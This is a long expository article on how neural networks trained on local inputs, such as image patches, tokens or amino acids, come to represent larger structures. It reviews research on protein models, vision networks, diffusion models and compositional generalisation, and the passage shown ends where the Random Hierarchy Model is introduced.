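# How neural networks trained on local inputs come to represent larger structures

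## Local inputs and the question they raise

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Many networks receive their input in small pieces, such as patches of an image, single words or letters, the moves of a board game, or the amino acids of a protein. The data does not label the larger structures these pieces belong to, like an object's outline, a grammatical phrase, the position on the board, or the protein's folded shape. Researchers in several fields nevertheless report that trained networks come to represent these structures. Their reports rest on different kinds of network and different kinds of evidence, so "the network has learned the structure" can mean quite different things.

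Proteins are a clear example. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. When the chain folds, two amino acids that are a hundred or more places apart in the string may end up side by side. Such a pair is called a contact, and biologists can learn a good deal about the folded shape from the full table of contacts, called the contact map. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, studied a network trained only to fill in hidden amino acids. Its training data included no folded structures. The researchers then used the known structures of 20 proteins to fit a small statistical model that predicts contacts from numbers the network computes internally for every pair of positions. On 14,842 other proteins, the small model predicted contacts more precisely, on average, than an established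 method that works from sets of related sequences.

This may not be enough to conclude that the network learned how proteins fold. The 20 structures taught the small model something, though perhaps only where in the network to look. The network might represent something general about folding, or it might store many fragments that tend to touch. And even if contacts can be predicted successfully, the network may not use them when it fills in a blank. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some vocabulary.

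### Networks, training and what researchers look for inside

A network consists of layers of units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The units' outputs for a given input are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input. In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every number from the layer below.

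Developers train a network by choosing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and adjusting the weights in many small steps that lower it. For some tasks people have to supply the right answers, such as the species of the animal in each photograph. Text and proteins supply their own. Developers split a sequence into tokens, the elements that the network receives one by one: a piece of a word, a move, an amino acid. In next-token prediction the network estimates each token from the ones before it, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product

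p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

In masked prediction, developers hide a random selection of tokens and the network estimates them from the rest. Training raises the sum of log p(xᵢ | all visible tokens) over the hidden positions i. In next-token prediction, the network has only the preceding context at each position. The review *Evaluating the advancements in protein language models for encoding strategies* notes this drawback, which masked prediction avoids. But both methods score the network on single tokens, and neither formula contains a term for a larger structure such as a contact, a phrase or a board.

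A convolutional layer connects nearby positions by sliding one small set of weights, the kernel, across the input. With a 3×3 kernel, each unit computes a weighted sum over a pixel and its eight neighbours. The layer uses the same nine weights everywhere in the image, or nine per channel if the image is in colour. The stride is the distance between one application of the kernel and the next.

In attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind most language models, each position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network scores each pair of positions i and j by taking the dot product of i's query and j's key and dividing it by √n, where n is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to one, and the output at i is the weighted sum of all the values. In matrix form this is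 softmax(QKᵀ/√n)·V. A transformer runs several such calculations, called heads, in each layer. The weights of a head form a table with one entry for every pair of positions, and Rao and colleagues extracted contacts from these tables. The distance between i and j does not appear in the formula, so position 5 can draw on position 400 as directly as on position 6.

A feature is a property of the input tracked by either a single unit or a direction in the activations, which is a weighted combination of several units. Directions matter because single units are often hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The paper defines a feature more strictly, as a unit of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. The looser definition is more useful for larger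 structures because it leaves open whether a feature such as "these two amino acids touch" has parts.

Researchers look for features with two main tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small model they train to predict a property from a network's activations, as in the protein case. In an intervention, they change the activations to see how the output changes.

### What "local input" can mean

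A local input is small in extent or made of small elements, with nothing larger marked or labelled in it. This definition covers three situations, which differ in what information the network can access.

With a *bounded window*, a unit or the whole model can receive input from only a small region. Changing a pixel outside the window has no effect on the unit's activation, and training cannot alter that.

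With *small elements*, the network has access to the whole sequence, but it arrives as individual letters, moves or amino acids, and the training signal concerns one element at a time. The data contain no marks that group these elements into larger structures.

With *short training inputs*, developers train a network on short sequences or small images and later apply it to longer or larger ones. The larger structure may then fit within a test input even though it never appeared in a training input.

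The protein model described above and three other systems show how these situations combine. An image-patch classifier cuts a photograph into small squares, scores each square separately for "cat" or "dog", and adds up the scores. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, which can be a small neural network. The rule computes each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. A board-game model receives a game as a list of moves, with no picture of the board, and predicts the next move.

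| System | What one unit or step can receive | What the whole model can receive | Kind of local input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-patch classifier | one patch | every patch, but only through a sum of scores | bounded window |
| Cellular automaton | a cell and its neighbours | a region that widens with every step | bounded window at each step |
| Board-game model | all moves so far | all moves so far | small elements |
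| Protein model | all visible amino acids | all visible amino acids | small elements, and short training inputs for very long proteins |

Rao and colleagues left 43 proteins out of their evaluation because each was longer than 1,024 amino acids, the longest stretch on which the network had trained. Their result therefore doesn't cover proteins above that length.

Claims about one kind of local input often fail for another. In the cellular automaton, information from a distant cell can arrive only through a long relay of small steps, so a network must assemble any larger structure that way. The protein model does not need a relay, because a single attention head can compare two amino acids at opposite ends of the chain. Impossibility arguments also fail to carry over. For the patch classifier, one can prove that no score depends on how two patches lie relative to each other, because each score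 uses only one patch. The board-game model receives even smaller elements, single moves, but no such proof exists for it because every prediction can draw on the entire game so far.

Conversely, a network with access to its whole input may not use all of it. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) hid nearly all of a protein from a later network of the same family, and found that it often still predicted a contact from two short segments and the amino acids next to them. From this behaviour alone, an observer could have mistaken it for a network with bounded windows. Finding out which inputs a network uses requires experiments like this one, because its architecture determines only which inputs it can receive.

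A convolutional network can run on an image larger than any in its training set because the same kernels slide across more positions. But its windows stay the same size in pixels, so a cat that filled one window in a small image may span several in a large one. A test on large images then measures both whether the network can handle more positions and whether it can handle bigger objects, without separating the two.

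### How far a stack of small windows reaches

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect it. In a single convolutional layer, it is the size of the kernel. In a deeper layer it is larger, because each unit draws on several units below, each with its own receptive field.

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the size by working backwards from the output. Suppose that a final unit depends on r neighbouring units in some layer, and that this layer has kernel size k and stride s. The windows of those r units start s positions apart, and each is k wide, so that together they span s·(r − 1) + k positions in the layer below. Applying this step repeatedly, down to the input, gives

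r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the layers, kₗ is the kernel size of layer l, and the bracket on the right is the product of the strides of all earlier layers (for the first layer it equals 1). In two dimensions the formula applies to height and width separately.

When every layer has stride 1, each 3×3 layer adds two pixels to the width of the input window that a unit can depend on. Three such layers give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7, so a unit in the third layer depends on at most 7×7 pixels. Ten layers give a width of 1 + 10 · 2 = 21. The window grows much faster with larger strides. Three 3×3 layers of stride 2 give 1 + 2 · 1 + 2 · 2 + 2 · 4 = 15 instead of 7. To span a photograph 224 pixels wide, a network needs 112 such layers with stride 1, or seven with stride 2.

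The formula gives an upper bound on the region of the input that can affect a unit. Strided layers may skip some pixels inside that region, and training may leave many of the weights near zero. If a network has several paths from input to output and their windows line up, the path with the largest window sets the region's size. Units near the border of an image have windows that extend past its edge into the padding.

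This calculation settles some disputes. If a researcher reports that a unit with a 7×7 window detects faces 100 pixels wide, the unit must be tracking something else that tends to accompany faces, perhaps a skin texture or the corner of an eye. The same arithmetic applies to the cellular automaton, where one update of a 3×3 neighbourhood is equivalent to one layer of stride 1. Although the rule is strictly local, a cell can depend on a region of 21×21 cells after ten updates, and on a square 2t + 1 cells wide after t updates.

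### Local windows that come from the data

Designers give networks small input windows because the assumption behind them often helps. Convolution combines two assumptions: that the useful features are small (locality) and that the same features are useful everywhere (weight sharing). *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) separates these assumptions in a mathematical model. It compares a convolutional network with a locally connected one, which has the same small windows but separate weights at each position. Both are trained to imitate a fixed convolutional network from random inputs with P positions and D numbers at each position.

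When the positions varied independently, the locally connected and convolutional networks followed the same course of learning, but the convolutional one needed exactly P times fewer steps. Locality separately reduced the number of examples the convolutional network needed, which was proportional to D with a kernel as small as the target's and to D log D with a larger one. Correlations between positions, which are common in real images, can reduce the benefit of weight sharing. When the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was tuned to the length of training, the locally connected network had the lower error in short runs and the convolutional one in long runs.

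Locality can also arise without being designed into the network. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a network with one fully connected hidden layer of 100 units, so every unit had a weight for every pixel. The network was trained on two classes of synthetic 28×28-pixel images. Brightness varied over short distances in one class and over distances twice as long in the other. To make the images, the researchers drew smooth random patterns from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve extended to many correlated pixels) and applied a function that flattens out at both ends to each pixel value, which produced sharp edges.

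The trained network classified more than 98% of images correctly. In about half of its hidden units, the weights had shrunk to nearly zero everywhere except in one small patch of the image. The remaining units had wave-like patterns of weights across the whole picture. To put a number on this, Ingrosso and Goldt used the inverse participation ratio,

IPR(w) = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)².

If n weights are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 1/n. A unit that weights all 784 pixels equally has a ratio of about 0.001, and one that depends on a single pixel has a ratio of 1. The ratio rose during training for the localised units and stayed very small for the others.

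As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt generated a second set of images from a Gaussian distribution, with the same pixel variances and pairwise correlations as the first set but without the sharp edges. The network was only slightly less accurate on these images, but none of its units became local. Pairwise correlations therefore cannot explain the local windows. The cause must be higher-order statistics, which are regularities that involve more than two pixels at a time, such as edges.

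A reduced model with one unit shows how this works. In outline, and for one class of images, its weights w change during training as

dw/dt = a · C w + b · ΔT(w, w, w)

where C holds the pairwise correlations, ΔT holds the part of the four-pixel statistics that pairwise correlations leave unexplained, b is a number and a is another that itself varies with w. For Gaussian images ΔT is zero, and the first term alone drives the weights towards a few waves. With sharp-edged images the second term comes into play and the weights gather in one place. In the full network the local windows also spread out to cover the input, and they closely resembled the kernels that a convolutional network learned on the same task.

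Ingrosso and Goldt used artificial data and a two-layer network, and they point out that fully connected networks do not develop convolutional structure on ordinary image-classification tasks without extra measures, such as removing weights during training. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, narrowed the condition further. In their analysis, whether local windows form depends on the excess kurtosis of single pixel values, which measures how heavy the tails of their distribution are compared with those of a Gaussian. It is zero for a Gaussian and reaches its minimum of −2 when a pixel takes two equally likely values, such as black and white. Sufficiently negative values produce local windows, and sufficiently positive values prevent them. In a network with 10 hidden units, data with an excess kurtosis of −0.93 gave sharply local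 windows, and data with 3.28 gave waves. Lufkin and colleagues also found a broad family of non-Gaussian distributions on which a single unit never becomes local, so non-Gaussian data alone are not enough to produce local windows.

Much larger networks may behave similarly. Image diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and they clean up each pixel based mostly on the pixels around it. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* presents evidence that this reliance on nearby pixels also comes from the statistics of the images.

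A small receptive field may thus be built into the network or learned in training, and researchers cannot always tell which from a picture of the weights. They can infer that a built-in window will hold for every input and training set, but a learned one depends on the training data, because the unit is still connected to all the other pixels and training on different images could make it use them.

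### Four questions to keep apart

Suppose, then, that someone reports of a network with local inputs, of whichever kind, that it represents a larger structure.

A probe can show that a network's activations carry information about a larger structure. This is weak evidence that the network represents the structure unless the probe does better than it could from simple properties of the input, because much of what looks like large-scale structure follows from the individual pieces.

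A network might build a larger feature from smaller ones by rules that also apply to new combinations, or it might store each common case whole. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) first analyses how networks learn tasks that are merely local, then turns to more complex data, in which larger elements consist of smaller sub-features. A network can do well on local tasks without any such hierarchy.

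A network's activations may contain information that has no effect on its output. Bereska and Gavves therefore distinguish the search for concepts in a network's representations from causal analysis of how it computes its outputs. Causal analysis is the one that addresses whether the network uses the information.

Some claims about what a network represents can be checked against independent evidence. Laboratories have measured the folded structures of many proteins, so researchers can compare a network's predicted contacts with those measurements. When a researcher names a feature after looking at a few examples, someone still has to devise a way to check independently that the name is right.

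Answering yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. A network can store thousands of fragments whole, use them in every prediction and agree well with laboratory measurements without composing anything. Another might build a feature from parts and depend on it heavily, even though biologists have no name for that feature.

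## Larger-scale features and sums of local evidence

A photograph of a bicycle contains spokes, a chain and a saddle, and each of these is good evidence for a bicycle on its own. A network can therefore classify many photographs correctly by adding up such evidence, whether or not the parts fit together. An additive model does exactly this. It splits the input x into pieces x₁, …, xₙ and computes

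f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Each gᵢ can be any function of piece i alone, even a deep network. For a yes-or-no question, the model outputs yes when the total exceeds a threshold. A feature is larger-scale if no such sum reproduces it, whatever the functions and threshold.

### Why a sum cannot tell whether two halves match

Suppose that every image has a left and a right half, each filled with pattern A or pattern B, and that the class is "the halves match". The images AA and BB belong to the class, while AB and BA do not. For any additive score,

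f(AA) + f(BB) = g₁(A) + g₂(A) + g₁(B) + g₂(B) = f(AB) + f(BA)

If a threshold t separated the classes, with the matching images above it, the left side would be greater than 2t and the right side at most 2t. But the two sides are equal, so no such threshold exists. The same argument works with the matching images below the threshold. An additive model can therefore classify at most three of the four images correctly. More training data or more powerful functions g₁ and g₂ won't help, because the proof requires only that each function receives one half.

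A sum of local evidence can detect some features that involve several pieces. To detect "both halves are A", a model can give one point for each A and set the threshold at 1.5. It can also tell AB from BA by using different functions on the left and right. A bag model applies the same function to every piece regardless of position, so it gives AB and BA the same score. A bag model therefore can't detect a change in arrangement alone, but a feature that no additive model can detect must involve a relation between pieces, such as whether they match.

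The definition also depends on the size of the pieces. If one piece is the whole image, every feature is trivially additive. An eye is a larger-scale feature relative to single pixels, but not relative to patches big enough to contain one. A claim that a network represents something "larger" is therefore incomplete without the size of the pieces used for comparison.

High accuracy doesn't show whether a network compares parts of an image or only adds up local evidence. Suppose the task is to detect whether an image's two halves match, and 60% of the images in a dataset are AA, 39% are AB or BA, and 1% are BB. The rule "one point for each A, threshold 1.5" is wrong only on BB, so it is right 99% of the time without comparing the halves. A network that does compare them, but makes a few mistakes, could have the same accuracy. A test set with equal numbers of each image would distinguish the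 two, because the additive rule's accuracy would fall to 75%. Ordinary photographs resemble the unbalanced dataset, because cat fur nearly always appears together with the shape of a cat.

### Classifying photographs from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well sums of local evidence can classify real photographs. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They modified ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, by replacing most of its 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, which do not widen the receptive field. In the three resulting networks, called BagNets, each unit of the last convolutional layer receives input from a patch of 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels in a 224×224 image. A BagNet computes the evidence for every class from each patch separately and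 averages it over all patches. It is a bag model because it applies the same function to every patch and an average is a sum divided by a constant.

Brendel and Bethge measured top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the five the network scores highest. With 17-pixel patches, accuracy was 80.5%, matching AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. With 33-pixel patches, it was 87.6%. Earlier bag models, which used hand-designed features, had reached at most 75%.

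Because the evidence is a plain average, Brendel and Bethge could trace each decision to particular patches. The strongest evidence for the tench, a large fish, often came from fingers against a greenish background, since people in these photographs tend to hold the fish up. Text on a T-shirt counted as evidence for a book jacket. An image of five unconnected wheels would give a bag model more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of a bicycle would.

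Ordinary networks may not work like a bag model, even though a bag model can do well. Brendel and Bethge tested this with a version of the identity used in the proof. In an additive model, masking several well-separated patches at once changes the score by the sum of the changes from masking each one alone. They masked about a quarter of the image, with the patches masked together and then separately, and correlated the results. VGG-16, an older convolutional network, showed few interactions between parts more than 30 pixels apart. The interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks.

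Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs with an algorithm that roughly preserves local features but not their arrangement. People found these images much harder to recognise, but VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. The algorithm does not work with deeper architectures such as ResNet. They suggested that deep networks had improved on the old bag models mostly through better tuning rather than a different strategy. Their evidence supports this well for VGG-16 but less well for the deeper networks, whose scores were less like a sum of local evidence.

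### Texture, shape and configuration

Other researchers had meanwhile tested ordinary networks on images whose local and global cues conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) reports that two 2018 studies, one by Baker and colleagues and one by Geirhos and colleagues, found that networks classified objects largely by texture rather than shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) reports that people choose the shape about 95% of the time in such tests, while standard networks like ResNet-50 choose the texture in 70 to 80% of trials.

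*Learning Object Focused Attention* (Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki, 2025) follows Baker and Elder in distinguishing local shape properties, such as a rabbit's ears, from configural ones, which depend on how the parts are arranged. A network that recognises rabbits by the outline of their ears uses shape, but it could still be adding up local evidence. To test whether networks use configuration, Baker and Elder (2022) cut silhouettes of objects along the horizontal midline, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, which disrupts the overall shape but leaves most of the local outline intact. They concluded that deep networks, unlike people, fail to capture configuration. Doshi and colleagues point out that the manipulation leaves symmetric shapes unchanged and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences.

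Doshi and colleagues also object to the standard shape-versus-texture score because it measures a preference between two cues. A network can score higher either by representing shape better or by representing texture worse. When they removed the conflicting texture from the background of the test images but not from the object, scores rose consistently across 86 networks, even though the networks had learned nothing new about shape.

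Their alternative is a set of visual anagrams. Each pair of pictures uses the same 16 square pieces in two arrangements that show different animals, such as a wolf and an elephant. They made 72 pairs with an image generator, covering nine animal categories. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network classifies both pictures correctly. Guessing gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A bag model whose patches coincided with the squares would get every pair wrong, because rearranging the squares doesn't change its output and it would give both pictures the same label.

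Doshi and colleagues tested 86 pretrained networks, with four randomly initialised ones as baselines. The table below shows some of the results. Its third column gives ordinary ImageNet accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring class. A vision transformer treats an image as a grid of small patches that exchange information through attention. "Self-supervised" networks learn from images without labels, and "language-aligned" ones learn to match images with text.

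| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | class labels | 41.38% | 2.78% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | class labels | 55.08% | 1.38% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | class labels | 61.28% | 5.5% |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/16 | class labels | 76.35% | 23.61% |
| Vision transformer DINOv2-B/14 | self-supervised | 84.1% | 61.11% |
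| Vision transformer SigLIP ViT-B/16 | language-aligned | 74.96% | 77.78% |

The supervised transformer and SigLIP have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP classified both pictures correctly in 56 of the 72 pairs and the supervised transformer in only 17. Real networks therefore show the same ambiguity as the matching-halves example. The best networks scored close to human participants, who viewed each picture for 750 milliseconds. Methods known to raise the shape-versus-texture score, such as training on images with altered textures, raised the Configural Shape Score little or not at all.

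A patch that straddles the border between two squares receives parts of both, so a network might recognise the animals from cues at the borders. The BagNets serve as a control because their patches also straddle the borders. They score close to chance, so this explanation is unlikely for cues up to 33 pixels wide.

A high Configural Shape Score is still not quite proof that a network relates the pieces to each other. The anagrams change the arrangement of the pieces, and an additive model with a different function for each position could in principle tell two arrangements apart, just as it can tell AB from BA. The researchers' own interventions on DINOv2 provide further evidence. In one layer at a time, they limited each patch's attention to patches at most one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this sharply reduced the score. When they blocked the nearby patches and left only the distant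 ones, the score hardly changed. If the network had just added up evidence from each position, cutting the links between distant patches should have made little difference. The low-scoring supervised transformer depended less on these links.

They also compared each layer's activations for different kinds of image pairs. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another language-aligned network that scored 77.78%, two pictures made of the same pieces had similar activations even if they showed different animals. By the last layers, pictures of the same animal had more similar activations, whether or not they shared pieces. In ResNet-50, which scored 16.67%, similarity depended mainly on the pieces up to the final layer.

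The anagrams cover only nine animals, all made by one image generator, and they concern the arrangement of whole objects. They do not show whether a network builds the object from reusable parts, as circuits that researchers have traced in some vision networks appear to do.

### Objects in fragments

Lonnqvist and colleagues studied global shape by removing almost all of the local evidence. They extracted the outlines of everyday objects from 12 categories and replaced them with disconnected fragments, at nine densities from 12% to 100% of the maximum number. The fragments were either short line segments that followed the outline or dots, called phosphenes, which have no direction. Joining such fragments into a continuous outline is called contour integration. Fifty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among the 12 categories, so chance accuracy was 8.3%.

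People were still right about half the time with 35% of the fragments. The researchers tested 1,038 networks using their existing class labels, a linear classifier trained on activations from the second-to-last layer for 120 other fragmented images, or both. With labels alone, most networks did barely better than chance. At the highest density of fragments, the fitted curves give an accuracy of roughly 83% for people, 44% for networks with the extra classifier and 15% for networks without it.

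Individual networks differed widely from these averages. Accuracy with the extra classifier rose steeply with the number of images a network had trained on (a correlation of 0.81), and networks approached human performance only with around 5 billion training images. The type of architecture mattered much less. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that handles both text and images, came close to human accuracy without any fitting. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks can learn contour integration from enough data, without connections designed for it.

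Part of their evidence for this is what they call integration bias, the difference in accuracy between line segments and dots. People were clearly more accurate with segments, and networks with a larger integration bias also recognised the objects better overall. Integration bias also correlated with training-data size, though less strongly (0.59). This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because a line segment also carries more local information than a dot. An additive model could gain some accuracy by using the direction of each segment at each position, without joining the segments.

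Most of these comparisons use networks that other developers trained, which differ in more than the amount of data. To get more direct evidence, the researchers trained small networks on ImageNet with fragmented images added. These networks acquired an integration bias and a stronger preference for shape over texture than a network trained specifically for shape. They also became slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour photographs.

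### What the vision studies establish

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, argue that how much convolutional networks rely on texture depends on the images, although the early results are often taken to mean that these networks are essentially texture classifiers. They trained networks with receptive fields between 11 and 227 pixels wide on ImageNet, on photographs of animals and on line drawings, which contain no texture. Wider receptive fields improved accuracy more on the drawings than on the animal photographs. Networks with narrow receptive fields remained much less accurate than the network with the widest, even when they had as many weights, so its advantage did not come mainly from its size.

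A network with a wide receptive field could still just add up local evidence. To test this, Farahat and colleagues froze the networks with narrow receptive fields and passed their features to a second network that could combine them across the whole image. If classification only required a sum over patches, the second network should help little, and shuffling the features beforehand should do no harm. The second network improved classification slightly on ImageNet and the animal photographs, and greatly on the drawings. From these results and the shuffling tests, they concluded that convolutional networks can use fairly long-range spatial relations, up to an intermediate scale but not the whole shape. The extent varied between datasets, and even between classes within ImageNet.

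The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Networks trained with class labels on ImageNet do rely heavily on local evidence, and BagNets show that such evidence is enough to do well on that task. But even ResNet-50 got 12 of the 72 anagram pairs right, where guessing would get about one, so it is not a pure bag model. The results for DINOv2, SigLIP and GPT-4o contradict the stronger claim that neural networks cannot represent global shape.

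What made the difference in those networks is less clear. Doshi and colleagues emphasise training without labels or with language, while Lonnqvist and colleagues emphasise the amount of data. Self-supervised and language-aligned networks were often trained on far more images than the supervised ones, so comparing finished networks cannot fully separate these explanations. Training the same architecture on the same images with different objectives would be a better test.

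### Image generators that work patch by patch

Image generators are a harder case, because they have to produce a whole object rather than name one. A diffusion model begins with pure noise. During training, developers add noise to images and the network learns to estimate the clean image. For a finite training set, one can write down the best possible estimate. If y is the noisy image, it is a weighted average of all training images φ,

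D(y) = Σ φ · W(φ | y), with W(φ | y) proportional to exp(−‖y − aφ‖² / 2σ²)

where a is the factor by which the noising process has shrunk the image and σ² is the variance of the noise. The weights add up to one, and images that resemble y get more weight. Each denoising step moves y towards the heavily weighted images, which increases their weight further, until a single image dominates. A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore only reproduce its training images.

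Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, explain why real diffusion models produce new images. In a convolutional network, the estimate for a pixel depends only on a window around it. The best estimate under this restriction is still a weighted average over the training images, but the weights for each pixel come from comparing its window with the same window in those images. Different parts of the picture can therefore match patches from different training images. Because the kernels are the same everywhere, the patches can also come from other positions. The generated image is a mosaic in which every small neighbourhood resembles some training patch.

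The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of 3×3 pixels. The rule can end at any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy this condition, but stripes one pixel wide do not. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained convolutional networks and compared the resulting pictures. The four datasets contained small images of handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and animals, and faces. For the best-matched architecture on each dataset, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula involves no training, although they calibrated the width of its window at each stage to the trained networks. It predicts individual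 pictures, which is much harder than predicting average behaviour.

The windows started wide and narrowed to less than about 5 pixels towards the end of the process. In the late steps, two ends of a garment more than a few pixels apart therefore develop independently, which explains the well-known fault that some generated pictures show trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves. The formula produced the same errors as the trained networks.

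In the late steps, the network's activations cannot represent the whole garment, because no estimate depends on enough of the picture to reflect the number of legs. In the early steps, the wider windows can set a rough layout, which persists in the partly cleaned picture that the model passes from each step to the next. As in a cellular automaton, information can travel further over many steps than in one. The picture can therefore contain a whole garment that no part of the network represents. The three-legged trousers suggest that nothing checks the layout afterwards.

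Some of the organisation comes from the edge of the image. Convolutional networks usually surround the image with zeros, so a pixel near the border has zeros in its window, and the estimate for that pixel can reflect its position. When Kamb and Ganguli removed this cue by joining opposite edges of handwritten digit images, the outputs looked more like texture and less like digits. On faces, one network whose receptive field covered the whole image was better described by a version of the formula that keeps patches at their original positions. This fits the dataset, in which eyes and mouths appear in similar places across images.

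Many diffusion models also contain attention layers, which can connect distant parts of the picture. On 100 pictures from one such model, the local formula still reached a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that memorises whole images. The most common type of output resembled the predicted mosaic but contained a more coherent object, often with a smoother background. Attention seems to supply some of the arrangement that the windows miss, though Kamb and Ganguli present this as a qualitative observation, not yet a theory.

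### Where the locality comes from and when it helps

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to the convolutional architecture. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* proposes that it comes from the training images instead, which would explain why models with attention also behave locally. As related evidence, *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, still produced coherent pictures after all its self-attention layers were restricted to windows of 13×13 positions.

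Despite this result, coherent pictures may still need long-range information. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026), which restricts attention in two other models in a similar way, notes that information from beyond the window can still enter through successive layers. By the receptive-field formula, ten layers with windows 13 positions wide reach 1 + 10 · 12 = 121 positions. In those two models, every patch also still receives the text prompt or class label, so each part of the picture can get the instruction "dog" without information from the other parts.

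Whether locality helps depends on what the model has to produce. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained models on synthetic scenes of one to three simple objects, along with information about the objects' locations, and then requested more objects than the models had seen in training. A model that received all the locations as marks on a grid could produce up to seven objects, while one that received them as a list of coordinates could produce up to three. When the grid marked only one randomly chosen object during training, the model could produce up to two.

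In the successful model, the estimate for each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and location marks, while in both failing models it also depended on distant marks. Bradley then rebuilt the two failing models so that distant marks and pixels could not affect the estimate, and each produced up to nine objects. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because the training data and the form of the location information stayed the same.

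A theorem in the same paper clarifies when to expect this. Bradley proves that the ideal estimate for each region of a picture depends only on that region and its own condition, such as "an object here", exactly when each condition controls its own region and the regions are statistically independent of each other. Separate objects in a synthetic scene nearly meet this requirement. The legs of a pair of trousers do not, because whether a third leg belongs in the picture depends on the other two. A strictly local model is therefore well suited to adding a ninth object to a scene, but poorly suited to giving trousers the right number of legs.

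Most text prompts do not divide a picture into regions either; the word "watercolour", for example, affects every pixel. Bradley found that the estimates made by SDXL, a large text-to-image model, depended mostly on nearby pixels, but that different parts of the prompt mostly influenced overlapping regions. Their effects were more separate in the network's learned internal features, where properties controlled by different words can be separate even if they occupy the same part of the picture.

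## Composition: wholes built from interchangeable parts

Whether a feature is larger-scale depends on whether a sum of local scores can reproduce it, not on how a network computes it. Suppose each half of an image shows pattern A or pattern B, and two networks both report correctly whether the halves match. The first has units that detect each pattern on each side, and it combines their outputs. The second has stored all four possible images with their answers. The networks behave identically on those four images. If pattern A also comes in a striped version, the first network only has to learn to treat the striped version as A, but the second needs a new entry for every image that contains stripes.

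### Three marks of composition

A network computes a whole by composition if

- it has features for the parts,
- it computes the whole from those features, and
- parts that mean the same are interchangeable, so that swapping one for another leaves the network's response to the whole unchanged.

Three claims need separate evidence: that a network represents parts, that it uses them to recognise the whole, and that the parts are interchangeable. A probe may find wheel features in a network that recognises bicycles, but the network might not use them and might respond to the complete bicycle directly. To rule this out, researchers have to trace the connections from the wheel features to the bicycle feature, or change the wheel features and see whether the bicycle feature responds differently. To show that wheels are interchangeable, they also need to replace a spoked wheel with a solid one and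 check that the bicycle feature's response stays the same.

A stored template lacks these properties because it recognises one arrangement as a whole. For example, a unit's weights might match a complete picture of a bicycle pixel by pixel. Such a unit has no separate feature for the wheel, and any change to the wheel makes the match worse. A network can also store many templates and give the same answer for all of them. If it has stored the bicycle with both the old wheel and the new one, swapping the wheels doesn't change its output, so an unchanged output alone does not establish composition.

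Compositional generalisation is a property of behaviour. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) describes it as the ability to respond correctly to new combinations of familiar components. For example, someone who knows "pink" and "elephant" can imagine a pink elephant. A network that composes will often generalise, but it may fail if its feature for "pink" becomes unreliable on unfamiliar objects. A network that uses stored templates instead may still pass a test if the new combinations closely resemble old ones.

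### A hierarchy with known parts

Nobody has a complete list of the parts that make up photographs, or of which parts have the same meaning. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) therefore constructed artificial data for which both lists exist. Their Random Hierarchy Model generates strings of symbols from class labels as follows.

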